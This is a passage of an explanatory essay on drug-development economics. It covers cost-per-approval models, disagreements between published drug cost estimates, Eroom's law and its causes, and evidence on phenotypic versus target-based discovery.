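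A higher pass rate in one phase saves money only if pass rates in the later phases hold up. Suppose companies raised the Phase II rate to 50% simply by being more lenient, and all the extra drugs then failed in Phase III. The same number of drugs would win approval, but more of them would have gone through the most expensive trials, and the cost per approval would rise by about $111 million.

Second, finding failures sooner saves money even when no more drugs succeed. If the model's pass rates were swapped, to 34% in Phase I and 54% in Phase II, the likelihood of approval would be the same, but fewer drugs would reach Phase II and each approval would cost $68 million less. This is difficult to achieve because most Phase I trials use healthy volunteers, in whom researchers can't tell whether a drug works.

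Bender and Cortés-Ciriano came to a similar conclusion in a 2021 analysis of AI in drug discovery, which also drew on Paul and colleagues' figures. They varied the speed, cost and failure rate of each stage and calculated the effect on a project's value. Reducing failures, particularly in human trials, had a much larger effect than making a stage faster or cheaper. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* calls their work a realistic assessment of what AI can do for drug discovery and predicts a modest near-term impact.

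All these calculations treat success rates as independent of what companies spend, but in practice the two are connected. A company might halve the cost of discovery by skipping experiments that would have exposed a bad target, then lose more in Phase II than it had saved. It could also use the savings from cheaper chemistry to study the biology more thoroughly, which would raise its success rate as well.

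### Why published costs disagree

Published estimates of the cost of a new drug range from $318 million to $2.8 billion, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. The highest figures come from DiMasi and colleagues. Their 2016 study used confidential data on 106 drugs from 10 companies, as *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* describes, and put the cost at about $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. Companies spent about $1.4 billion of this, including roughly $430 million before the first human dose, and the rest was the cost of capital.

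In 2020 Wouters and colleagues used public financial filings instead, and found a median cost of about $985 million and a mean of $1.3 billion, both including the costs of failures and capital. Anyone can check these filings, unlike confidential surveys. But the researchers found usable data for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018. Large companies rarely publish what they spend on each drug, so the sample over-represents small companies, many of them working on rare diseases. By one estimate quoted in *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*, a rare-disease drug costs only 23% as much to develop as other drugs.

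Sertkaya and colleagues, in 2024, estimated the cost of developing a drug from the typical cost of each stage. A successful drug alone cost about $173 million. Including failures raised the figure to $516 million, and including the cost of capital raised it to $879 million. Deloitte's estimate for 2025, which covers large drug companies, is $2.67 billion.

Some of the disagreement comes from whether a figure includes the cost of capital, which nearly doubles the total in DiMasi's study and more than doubles it in Paul's. This is a real cost to investors but not a cash expense, and its size depends heavily on the return that the researchers assume. Without the cost of capital, DiMasi's $1.4 billion is still almost three times Sertkaya's $516 million. Large companies may run bigger and more expensive trials, and may also count more of their general research spending, which could explain some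 of this gap.

Estimates of spending per approval also depend on the assumed failure rate. Using BIO's success rates for human trials and review in Paul and colleagues' model, while keeping the cost of each stage the same, raises the estimate from $873 million to about $1.2 billion, an increase of more than a third.

Estimates of how much AI could save should therefore compare costs calculated by the same method. Sertkaya's figure is lower than DiMasi's only because the two studies used different accounting and samples, not because drug development became more productive.

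### Waiting for a disease's first effective drug

A patient whose disease has no treatment must wait until the first of many candidates succeeds. If one new candidate for the disease enters Phase I every year, and each has an 8% chance of approval, an average of 11.5 candidates fail before one succeeds. If the early stages take 5.5 years and trials and review take 8, the average wait from the start of the first project is 25 years, almost twice the 13.5 years it takes to develop the successful drug.

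If the early stages took no time, the first candidate would enter trials 5.5 years sooner and the wait would fall to 19.5 years. Doubling each candidate's chance of success to 16% would cut the wait to just under 19 years. Bringing two candidates a year into trials instead of one would have almost the same effect, but it would also double the yearly cost of trials.

The slow failures of multiple sclerosis drugs are not unusual. Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials finished about eight months earlier in programmes that then stopped than in those that continued. But in Phase III, trials of failed drugs ended about three months later than trials of successful ones.

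Companies can avoid some of the waiting by testing candidates in parallel. If 20 candidates each have an 8% chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%, which leaves about an 81% chance of at least one success. Raising that to 95% would take 36 candidates.

Assuming that drugs fail independently is optimistic, though, because companies often pursue the same target. They read the same papers, and a rival's interest in a protein can make it look like a safer choice. If the protein turns out not to drive the disease, every drug that acts on it is likely to fail.

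As a simple model, suppose that each target has a 20% chance of being right, and that a candidate has a 40% chance of approval if its target is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each candidate then has an 8% chance of approval overall (0.2 × 0.4), but the chance of getting at least one drug from 20 candidates depends on how many targets they cover.

| Number of targets | Candidates per target | Chance of at least one approval |
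|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 81% |
| 10 | 2 | 75% |
| 4 | 5 | 56% |
| 1 | 20 | 20% |

Every row averages 1.6 approvals, but with a single target those approvals arrive together or not at all. Patients get nothing four times out of five, and the fifth time they get about eight drugs that do much the same thing. Statistics on the industry's overall success rate can't show this difference, which matters a great deal to someone with the disease.

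Alzheimer's disease is an example. A protein fragment called amyloid builds up in patients' brains, and an enzyme called BACE1 helps produce it. Between 2017 and 2019, Merck, Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly with AstraZeneca, Novartis with Amgen, and Biogen with Eisai all stopped advanced trials of drugs that block BACE1. The drugs reduced amyloid but didn't slow the disease, and in several trials patients who took them did slightly worse on tests of thinking and memory. Patients learned little more from these five attempts than they would have from one or two.

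Candidates for different targets can also fail together, for instance if researchers chose them all with the same misleading animal test or gave them all to patients whose disease was too advanced. Spreading the attempts also means trying less familiar targets, which may be less likely to succeed. In the model, however, even if using 20 different targets halved each candidate's chance of approval to 4%, the chance of at least one approval would be about 56%, compared with 20% when all the candidates share one target.

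## Eroom's law: how the decline is measured and what has happened since 2010

The number of new drugs per research dollar halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010. Jack Scannell and three colleagues named this decline Eroom's law in a 2012 paper.

### The calculation

For each year, Scannell and his colleagues divided the number of new drugs by the amount the industry spent on research:

new drugs per billion dollars = new FDA approvals ÷ industry research spending (in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars)

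The approvals cover new molecular entities, whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before, and new biologics, such as antibodies, which living cells produce. The spending figures came from PhRMA, the US drug makers' trade association, according to *Counting Clinical Trials* (Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller, 2024). In 2008, for example, PhRMA's members spent about $50 billion and the FDA approved 21 new drugs, or 0.42 drugs per billion dollars. In the 1970s the figure was about 10, according to *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery*.

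The 2012 paper put the total fall at about 80-fold, while Scannell later described it as roughly a hundredfold. The two figures are closer than they look, because a small change in the halving time makes a large difference over 60 years:

total fall = 2^(60 ÷ halving time in years)

| Halving time | Halvings in 60 years | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 years | 6.7 | 102-fold |
| 9.5 years | 6.3 | 80-fold |
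| 10 years | 6.0 | 64-fold |

Nobody can measure the halving time to within six months from data this rough, so 80 and 100 are really the same estimate.

A drug approved in 2008 depended mostly on money spent years earlier, so the 2012 paper repeated the calculation using spending from five years before each approval. The trend hardly changed, as expected. If spending doubles every nine years, spending five years earlier is always lower by the same proportion, so using it raises every point on the graph by about 47% without changing the slope.

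Scannell and his colleagues also measured the decline over separate ten-year periods and found fairly similar rates. A single event, such as the tightening of US drug law in 1962, can't explain a fall that continued at much the same pace for decades afterwards.

Almost all of the fall came from rising spending. Approvals averaged 21 a year between 1950 and 2008 and stayed roughly flat, apart from a brief peak of just over 50 in 1996. PhRMA's members increased their research spending by about 12% a year from 1970, or 7% to 8% after inflation. At 8% a year, spending doubles every nine years and grows a hundredfold in 60 years.

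Eroom's law is therefore about cost. It is not direct evidence about speed, because the time each drug takes doesn't enter the calculation.

### The comparison with computer chips

Drugs are also one of the cases in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an economics paper that appeared in a journal in 2020. Its starting point is a simple identity:

growth from new ideas = effective number of researchers × research productivity

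If research effort keeps rising and the result doesn't, productivity must be falling. Bloom and his co-authors found this pattern in computer chips, crop yields and medicine. For drugs, they measured the result as the yearly number of new molecular entities, which had stayed about level while research effort grew.

They found that research productivity in chips, the field that the name "Eroom" contrasts with drug development, has fallen by about 7% a year. That is about the same rate as a halving every nine years. In a passage quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2020), they calculate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

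Research productivity fell at a similar rate in chipmaking and drug development, but only chips improved enormously. They kept improving rapidly for decades because companies kept adding researchers. Moore's law tracks the chip industry's output, whereas Eroom's law tracks the drug industry's output per dollar. The comparison between the two fields is loose, because doubling chip density is a proportional improvement, while a new drug adds one to the total number of drugs.

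### What the count leaves out

Every approval counts as one, so very different drugs get equal weight. The 46 drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2025 included the first treatment for Barth syndrome, a life-threatening genetic disease that affects the heart and muscles. They also included a version of the cancer drug Keytruda that doctors can inject under the skin, although Keytruda itself had already been on the market for a decade.

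The count also leaves out new uses for existing drugs. Companies run many trials to find new uses for drugs they already sell, and these trials add to spending but not to the number of new drugs. For example, a cancer drug that is later approved for ten more kinds of tumour still counts once.

Some counts of new drugs exclude vaccines. The FDA's standard list covers only approvals by its main drug centre, while a separate centre approves vaccines and blood products, according to Our World in Data's *New drugs approved in the United States* (2025). The standard list therefore omits the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. Including the second centre would have raised the 2025 total from 46 to 58.

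Early approvals are also hard to compare with modern ones because US law did not require companies to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Some of the early drugs might not pass a modern review. If so, counting them makes the industry look more productive in the 1950s than it was, and the decline look steeper. The number of early approvals is also uncertain. In 1974 the head of the FDA gave Congress a count of 360 new drugs for 1951 to 1962, but the agency's later records list only 227. If the higher figure is right, early productivity was almost 60% higher than the later records imply, and the decline was steeper.

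The spending data are also incomplete, because PhRMA's members are mostly large companies. By 2008 the world's roughly 4,300 biotechnology companies were spending about $28 billion a year. Adding this to the $50 billion in the example above lowers the 2008 result from 0.42 drugs per billion dollars to 0.27. Biotechnology companies hardly existed in 1950, so leaving out their spending makes the decline look smaller than it was, especially as the count of approvals includes their drugs.

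None of these problems seems large enough to account for a hundredfold fall. Correcting for them might change the estimated decline by a factor of about two in either direction. They matter much more for judging the years since 2010, when the changes have been small.

The delay between spending and approval also makes the effect of AI much harder to see. At the recent median of just over eight years in trials and review, a candidate that enters human trials in 2026 will win approval in about 2034 if it succeeds. If AI let companies put twice as many good candidates into trials next year, their spending would rise almost immediately, but the extra approvals would not arrive until the mid-2030s. The number of drugs approved per dollar would fall for several years, even though the technology was working.

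### Measuring health or profit instead

Ideally, the calculation would use the health that patients gain from new drugs. Kristopher Hult, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, tried to measure this. According to Feyman's *Is Pharmaceutical Productivity In Decline?*, Hult combined the number of people who used each drug, how consistently they took it, and how many years of healthy life it gave them. He also counted improvements to existing drugs, such as new formulations and combinations, which made up more than half of prescriptions for non-generic drugs.

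By this measure, productivity rose by about 30% from 1980 to 2009. A halving every nine years would have cut the number of drugs per dollar to about a ninth over the same period.

The 30% figure needs some caution. Hult estimated that the total health value of drugs more than tripled, so for productivity to rise by only 30%, spending must have grown by a factor of two or three. Eroom's law implies much faster growth in spending, so the two results probably differ in how they measure spending as well as benefit. In Hult's model, productivity eventually falls to about 78% of its 1980 level because there are too few new drugs to improve.

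Profit followed a different path. Scannell measured the industry's return on equity, which is its yearly profit as a share of its owners' capital, and counted research as a long-term investment, like a factory. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Lubroth, he said that returns on research were stable and unusually high from the 1960s, when his data begin, until about 2000. Over the same 40 years, drug research became steadily less productive by another measure.

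This was possible because profits per drug rose along with costs. *A Ricardian-Demand Explanation for Changing Pharmaceutical R&D Productivity*, an economics working paper, argues that the growth in research spending per drug since the late 1980s was a profitable response to demand. The title refers to the economist David Ricardo, who explained how rising demand for grain leads farmers to cultivate poorer land, where each extra bushel costs more to grow but people will pay enough to make it worthwhile. On this view, rising costs per drug may be a sign that society wants more medicines and will pay for the ones that are harder to develop.

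In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research spending, but research spending has since overtaken it. Returns began to fall around 2000, and by the time Scannell wrote his OECD essay they were roughly comparable with those in other industries. He told Lubroth that returns in recent years were probably lower than investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk.

### The break in the trend

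Around 2010 the number of new drugs per dollar stopped falling. A 2020 paper by Ringel, Scannell and colleagues described a modest rise, along with a large increase in approvals. The FDA's main drug centre approved an average of about 47 new drugs a year from 2016 to 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026), roughly twice the rate before 2010.

| 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
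|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

The fall from 50 approvals in 2024 to 46 in 2025 means very little, because if approvals arrived at random around a constant average of 47 a year, about a third of years would still differ from that average by seven or more.

Ringel and colleagues linked the improvement partly to genetics. Researchers can now identify groups of patients who share the same faulty gene, often in rare diseases with a simple cause, and develop drugs that act on the effects of that fault. For these diseases, they can also build laboratory tests that better predict what will happen in people. Genetics has been much less helpful in common diseases, where a single gene usually plays a small part.

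Other changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is due to genetics. For example, approvals based on a single study became common. If the FDA now accepts less evidence for some drugs, part of the rise reflects a change in what an approval means, a problem that also affects comparisons with the 1950s.

There is some evidence that drug candidates themselves became more successful. *The endless frontier?* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) compared projects that entered each stage of development in 2010 to 2013 with those from the previous decade. Failure rates had fallen at every stage, although the change in Phase III was not statistically significant. Failures in human trials were still more common than in the 1990s. Much of the improvement in the early stages came from cancer research. Companies were also quicker to identify the projects they would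 drop.

These researchers normally counted a project as a failure if it had not reached the next stage within four years. A drug that moved faster could therefore count as a success instead of a failure without being any more likely to reach patients. Their results still fit with the recovery after 2013 that Wong and colleagues found.

The new drugs tend to treat fewer people. Half of the 46 approved in 2025 had orphan status, and Ringel and colleagues found that the number of eligible patients per new drug had declined as approvals rose. If approvals double while the number of eligible patients per drug halves, the number of people who could benefit from a new drug each year stays the same. Each person may benefit more, because many rare diseases previously had no treatment. But the doubling of approvals probably overstates the improvement for patients as a whole.

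### Has productivity risen, or only stopped falling?

In 2026, Scannell said that the number of drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. He told Lubroth that things had stopped getting worse but had not obviously got better.

Other spending data suggest a clearer improvement. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya et al., 2024) reports that research spending by PhRMA's members rose 27.9% after inflation between 2008 and 2019. A National Science Foundation survey of the wider industry shows a similar increase of 25.8%. If approvals doubled while spending rose 28%, the number of drugs per dollar increased by more than half.

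That estimate is probably too generous, because the researchers adjusted for medical inflation, which has outpaced general inflation. An ordinary price index would show faster growth in spending. Even if the estimate is right, at the old rate of decline a gain of that size would undo less than six of the 60 years from 1950 to 2010. The difference between a flat trend and a modest rise is small compared with the earlier fall.

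Durvasula and colleagues approached the question by counting clinical trials. Bloom and his co-authors had measured research effort with a keyword search of medical publications, and found a steep increase in trials. The search also picked up articles that only discussed trials, such as literature reviews, and these had become more common. To filter these out, Durvasula's team had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 label a sample of abstracts, then used the labels to train smaller models to sort the rest. The models wrongly included or missed fewer than 5% of articles.

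They found about 150,000 publications reporting trials of medicines from 2010 to 2022, with no marked increase from year to year. The quality of the trials, judged partly by how often other researchers cited them, was also stable. They combined this with evidence from Sertkaya and colleagues that the cost of trials had stayed roughly constant since 2000, and concluded that the data could not rule out stable productivity since 2010.

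This agrees with Scannell's assessment of the same years. Durvasula and colleagues go further and argue that little evidence remains for a persistent decline, but their census starts in 2010, just when the decline stopped, so it can't test for a decline over the previous 60 years. The census does weaken the case Bloom and his co-authors made from trial counts, but it leaves their simpler comparison of approvals and spending largely intact.

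The evidence on costs is also not settled enough to support the argument. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a retrospective on the consulting firm's yearly study of large drug companies, puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Inflation accounts for only part of the increase. However, the trend at large companies may differ from the trend across the whole industry.

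### Returns since 2010

Deloitte's main measure is the internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate that would turn the money spent on research into the profits expected from it. The average for the companies in its study fell almost every year, from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019. Over the same decade, approvals rose and the number of drugs per dollar stopped falling, so profit did worse than output, the reverse of the earlier pattern.

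Returns fell partly because new drugs were aimed at smaller groups of patients. Deloitte attributes the fall to rising trial costs, longer development times and lower sales forecasts per drug as companies turned to more specialised treatments. A drug for a rare disease counts as one approval, as does a drug for high blood pressure, but it usually has far fewer buyers.

Deloitte's figures are also an imperfect guide to productivity because they rest on forecasts for drugs in late development and exclude drugs once they are approved. COVID-19 products raised the average projected return to 6.8% in 2021. It fell to 1.2% the next year, the lowest in the series, when the most valuable of those products reached the market. Research productivity is unlikely to have fallen that much in a year. Scannell points out that samples of prominent companies can also mislead, because these companies attract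 attention for past successes that were partly luck, and their later results tend to drift back towards the industry average.

By 2025 the average return on late-stage research at the world's largest drug companies had recovered to 7.0%. Much of the recovery came from GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. The return excluding these drugs was 2.9%, so they accounted for more than half of the total, although they added only a handful of approvals to the count used to measure Eroom's law.

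## Why output per dollar fell while research tools improved

Research tools improved greatly while the number of new drugs per research dollar fell. The 2012 paper that named Eroom's law gives several examples. New ways of making many related molecules at once let each chemist produce perhaps 800 times as many as before. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a compound against a protein fell about tenfold. Yet the share of small-molecule drugs (made by chemists, unlike biologics) that got through human trials stayed about the same for 50 years.

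In Paul and colleagues' model, the number of drugs per dollar would rise by only a third even if discovery cost nothing. That may be why huge gains in the laboratory helped so little, but it doesn't explain why output per dollar fell.

The success rate and the number of approvals per year both stayed roughly flat, so the number of candidates entering trials can't have grown by anything like a hundredfold. Most of the increase in spending per drug must therefore have come from spending more on each candidate, not from a higher share of candidates failing.

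"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) proposed four causes. Scannell has since written that a good explanation must account for both the size of the fall and its steady progress over decades. Four causes could do this together. If each cut productivity by a factor of 3.2, the combined fall would be a hundredfold, and each would need to get worse by only about 2% a year.

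### Competition from cheap older drugs

The 2012 paper calls the first cause the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them, and new drugs similarly have to compete with cheap older ones. When a drug's patent expires, other companies can sell copies, called generics, often for about 10% of the original price. Scannell reports that generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%.

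For example, H2 blockers and proton pump inhibitors, two families of drugs that reduce stomach acid, treat stomach ulcers safely and effectively, and most are now cheap. A new drug that worked equally well would have been extremely valuable in 1970, but today few insurers would pay much extra for it. Companies therefore move to diseases where research has a worse record, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

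A company that stays has to show a smaller improvement, which takes a larger trial. For a trial comparing two equal groups, a standard approximation is

patients per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

where d is the expected difference between the groups, divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. This gives the trial about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a drug beats a dummy pill by half a standard deviation, the trial needs about 64 patients per group. If it beats an existing drug by half as much, it needs 256.

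Competition from older drugs grows steadily as effective drugs accumulate and their patents expire, but generics can't explain most of the fall in productivity before 1994. At a halving every nine years, productivity had already fallen about 30-fold by then, when two-thirds of US prescriptions were still for branded drugs. Good drugs still under patent would also have raised the medical standard, but they left competitors more room to charge a high price.

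Competition from generics affects new drugs more through the market than through regulation. The FDA doesn't generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones, and companies can often test against a placebo. Competition therefore probably affects which diseases companies choose, and what they can charge, more than it affects the cost of every trial.

### Less tolerance of risk

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the US Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendment, which required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Later scandals tended to add requirements, and regulators seldom removed them. More safety studies and larger trials raise the cost of every drug candidate, including those that fail.

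Some direct evidence suggests that regulation affects productivity. The 2012 paper's graph shows productivity dropping after the 1962 law and rising in the mid-1990s, when the FDA used new fees from drug companies to hire reviewers and clear a backlog of applications. The burden may also fall more heavily on smaller companies. *Longitudinal study of the impact of three major regulations*, a paper on the Korean drug industry, cites research that found FDA rules reduced research productivity at smaller US companies.

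The 1990s episode also suggests a limit to how much regulation explains. Approvals peaked in 1996 at about two and a half times their usual level, then fell back. That change is small compared with the hundredfold fall in output per dollar, and clearing a backlog mostly brings forward approvals that would have come later anyway. Scandals would also tend to produce sudden drops followed by plateaus, not a steady decline.

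Scannell told Lubroth in 2026 that he would now rename the "cautious regulator" cause, because the name makes the caution seem like the regulator's fault when it probably reflects wider social expectations. He said most people would not want to go back to 1950, given that doctors then treated patients as "experimental material".

This caution raised costs and also removed a way of making discoveries. The first antipsychotics and antidepressants came from observing what drugs did to patients, before anyone could convincingly explain how they worked. Researchers can still run small studies to learn how a drug acts in people, but *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* describes several pressures against them. Regulators rarely accept the results in place of traditional trial outcomes, ethical review is slow even for small studies, and companies reward project leaders for moving compounds forward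 quickly. Companies choose what they reward, so regulators aren't responsible for the whole decline in this kind of research.

### Spending more because returns were good

For decades drug research was so profitable that companies had little reason to economise. As a result, they responded to problems by adding people and projects, which the 2012 paper calls the "throw money at it" tendency. They did this partly because rivals were doing the same and a large research budget was a sign of status.

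Drug companies kept increasing their research spending after returns began to fall around 2000. *The Oncopig Cancer Model as a Complementary Tool for Phenotypic Drug Discovery* puts the industry's spending at $26.0 billion in 2000 and an estimated $58.8 billion in 2015, an increase of roughly 65% after general inflation. Scannell suggested a reason in a 2020 interview quoted in *Cancer medicines*. A few very successful drugs earn a disproportionate share of the profits, and as long as some companies are succeeding, it is hard for the others to drop out. Managers can keep telling shareholders that the next big success will be theirs.

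Steady growth in spending fits the steadiness of the decline in output per dollar better than any other cause, but it doesn't explain why the extra money produced no extra drugs. Suppose that companies fund their best projects first, so that approvals rise only with the square root of spending. A hundredfold increase in spending would then have raised approvals tenfold, from about 20 a year to 200, and output per dollar would have fallen tenfold. Since approvals did not rise, something else must have prevented the other 180 a year.

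Some of the extra spending may have been a sensible response to growing demand for medicines. Eroom's law doesn't separate that from careless spending.

### Too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening

The fourth cause is what the 2012 paper calls the "basic research-brute force" bias. The paper argues that the industry overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a drug candidate's chance of working in people.

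In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell describes how the industry's methods changed. In the 1960s, the pharmacologist James Black developed beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, to act on receptors that nobody had isolated. Researchers inferred that a receptor existed from how different tissues responded to different compounds. Scannell recalls that the beta-blockers were tested on a piece of beating guinea pig heart, so a compound that did well had already shown that it could affect living tissue in a useful way.

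Brian Warrington, a chemist and co-author of the 2012 paper, worked with Black on the H2 blockers in the early 1970s. The team did some of its testing in live animals, where it could measure stomach acid, side effects and how the drug moved through the body in the same experiment. Each round was slow and expensive and tested very few compounds, but the team quickly learned whether a change that made a molecule stronger also made it worse in some other way.

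By the 1990s a target usually meant a single protein. Companies could isolate it, test huge numbers of compounds against it and pick the ones that bound most tightly. This was faster and easier to organise, but in the early years chemists often improved a compound's potency before its other properties. By the time they tested it in animals, it could have too many other faults to fix.

The main evidence for this cause is the flat success rate in trials, which should have risen if molecular biology had made candidates much more likely to work. But a tool that doesn't help would leave productivity unchanged, apart from the cost of the tool. The new methods could explain a large fall only if they were worse than the ones they replaced, or if companies spent enormous sums on them. The timing is also a problem, because most of the fall had already happened by the time the industry adopted mass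 screening in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

### What happened when companies mass-screened for antibiotics

Antibiotics are a test of mass screening because companies applied it thoroughly and published the results. After scientists completed the first genome sequence of a bacterium in 1995, companies could search whole genomes for proteins that drugs could target. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), GlaxoSmithKline's account of its own programme, reports that the company evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 mass-screening campaigns over seven years.

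The 70 campaigns produced five leads, or compounds good enough to develop further. Vallance (2014), then the company's head of research, compared this 7% success rate with an industry average of 80% across all diseases. Paul and colleagues' model implies a lower benchmark of about 60% from target to lead, which is still far above 7%. Pfizer did no better, with four leads from 62 screens.

Most of GlaxoSmithKline's screens tested compounds on isolated enzymes, but a compound that blocks an enzyme in a test tube may never reach it inside a living bacterium. The targets themselves were not the main problem. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) lists the difficulty of finding synthetic compounds that could get into bacterial cells among the reasons for the failure. Running the same tests faster would have produced more compounds that could not get in.

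Older methods tested far fewer compounds, but under more realistic conditions. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, reports that researchers around 1930 got better results from a few hundred compounds tested in animals than companies got from about 10 million compounds in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because the early researchers were looking for the first antibacterial drugs, while their successors needed drugs that worked differently from all the existing ones. Some of Pfizer's screens also used whole bacterial cells, which should have revealed which compounds couldn't get in, yet its success rate was about the same. The collections of compounds may have been unsuitable for antibiotics, whatever test was used.

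Companies had also turned to genomics because an older method was yielding fewer new compounds. Most antibiotics came from screening soil microbes in the 1940s to 1960s, and Lewis writes that this became impractical because researchers kept finding compounds they already knew. The antibiotic record is strong evidence that mass screening can fail badly, but weaker evidence that companies would have found more drugs by continuing to screen soil microbes.

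### Did searching by target make discovery less productive?

The alternative to starting with a target is phenotypic screening, which tests whether a compound has a useful effect on a cell, tissue or animal without requiring researchers to know how it works. In 2011 Swinney and Anthony examined how researchers had found the 259 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1999 to 2008. Of these, 75 were first in class, meaning they worked in a new way, and 50 of the 75 were small molecules. Phenotypic screening had produced 28 of the 50 and target-based screening 17, even though the industry was by then concentrating on targets.

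Target-based screening produced 83 drugs that followed an existing one, compared with 30 from phenotypic screening, probably because the first drug had already shown that acting on the target helps patients.

The results also varied by disease. The study's table, reproduced in the Italian lecture slides *Come vengono scoperti i nuovi farmaci?*, shows that phenotypic screening produced seven first-in-class drugs for the brain and nervous system, while target-based screening produced only one. For cancer, target-based screening produced five and phenotypic screening three. *Useful Fictions or Distorting Frames?* (Shaywitz, 2026) uses the schizophrenia drug clozapine as an example of what target-based screening can miss. Clozapine acts on at least five families of receptor and may work because of the combination, so a screen for the strongest effect on one receptor could easily have rejected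 it. Shaywitz adds that concentrating on one target has worked especially well for diseases with a single genetic cause.

A drug approved in 1999 may have come from research in the 1970s, before target-based methods were common. Swinney and Anthony considered this objection but saw no strong sign of a delay in their data. However, their data covered only ten years of approvals, which is a short period for detecting one.

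Researchers at the drug company Novartis later extended the period to 2013 and reached a different conclusion. They classed 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs as target-based, including 33 biologics. Of the 33 drugs found without a target in mind, they attributed only eight to true phenotypic screening, which tests many compounds for a visible effect. The other 25 began with compounds whose effects researchers already knew something about. All but four of the 33 drugs found without a target originated before 1985, roughly when the technology for target-based discovery arrived. These drugs also took longer, with a median of 25 years from the first published idea to approval, against 20 for target-based drugs.

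The Novartis analysis covers a longer period, so it is the better guide to whether target-based discovery can work, and it clearly can. But neither analysis measures productivity, because neither counts failed projects or what they cost. The table shows how productive the alternative would have been for the same effort, on the illustrative assumption that three-quarters of the effort on small molecules went into target-based projects.

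| Drugs counted as the alternative | Alternative | Target-based | Alternative's relative yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotypic screening, Swinney and Anthony | 28 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| All small molecules found without a target, Novartis | 33 | 45 | 2.2 times |
| Phenotypic screening only, Novartis | 8 | 45 | 0.5 times |

The bottom row understates how well phenotypic screening performed, since much of the remaining effort would have gone into the other 25 drugs. Still, the choice of definition changes the answer almost tenfold, so these counts can't show how much the move to targets contributed to Eroom's law. Even Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs*, a commentary sympathetic to phenotypic screening, concedes that the method is inefficient.

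### Were the easy discoveries used up?

A rival explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. This could produce a decline of any size, and a steady one if each discovery was a little harder than the last. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in computer chips and agriculture. This makes the explanation more plausible, because new products in those industries don't have to compete with cheap generics of older drugs or win FDA approval.

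The 2012 paper distinguishes the loss of low-hanging fruit, which makes new drugs harder to find, from competition with older drugs. In this second case, the Beatles problem, existing drugs make new ones less valuable, even if the new ones are just as easy to find. Scannell and his co-authors thought the Beatles problem mattered more. Scannell points out that the number of possible drug molecules is practically unlimited and that many targets remain unexploited. He argues that it is still easy to think of new treatments, but that there is little reward for developing them in areas with good generics.

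Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023) analysed 356,403 clinical trials over four decades and found that more than 96% involved previously tested targets. The drugs in those trials acted on only 12% of the proteins in the human interactome, the network of proteins that interact with one another. At the current pace, it would take 170 years to reach every protein that a drug could act on.

The industry still has untested drug targets, but it may have run out of easy ones, because most untested proteins may have little influence on disease or may cause harm when a drug blocks them. Companies also have good reasons to prefer a target that has already worked in people. The number of untried targets is therefore a poor measure of how many good drugs remain.

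The idea that the easy drugs were found first is difficult to test because nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will be easy, and a drug may look easy only because someone has already found it. But soil microbes stopped yielding new antibiotics, which is a clear case of one source running low. "Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" (2012) questions how much this idea explains, but doesn't rule out other such cases.

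### How Scannell's diagnosis changed

In 2026 Scannell told Lubroth that the four causes were still broadly correct for 1950 to 2010. He thought the tendency to throw money at problems had probably changed somewhat since returns began to fall. His largest revision concerns the fourth cause. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* (2025), a summary of an article by Scannell, describes the core problem as a collapse in the predictive validity of preclinical models. Predictive validity is how closely a laboratory test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that trials in patients would give.

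Scannell and colleagues suggest that the success of older drugs contributes to this. A good laboratory model of a disease leads to good drugs. When these become cheap generics, companies stop working on the disease and no longer need the model. Tests of stomach acid, for example, helped researchers find ulcer drugs so effective that they had little further use for the tests. A bad model never leads to a drug good enough to end the search, so researchers can keep using it for decades. The models still in commercial use therefore get worse on average, even if no individual model does.

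This is a better explanation than overconfidence alone because it predicts a gradual decline beginning well before mass screening. It also explains why better tools might not have raised the success rate, since they could have been compensating for worse models. However, it is hard to check because, as the authors acknowledge, researchers almost never try rejected candidates in people and so can rarely measure a model's predictive validity directly. A flat success rate could mean that worsening models cancelled out improving tools, or that neither changed much. Scannell also has a commercial interest, since his consulting firm's clients include companies that sell disease models.

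### What the causes mean for faster discovery

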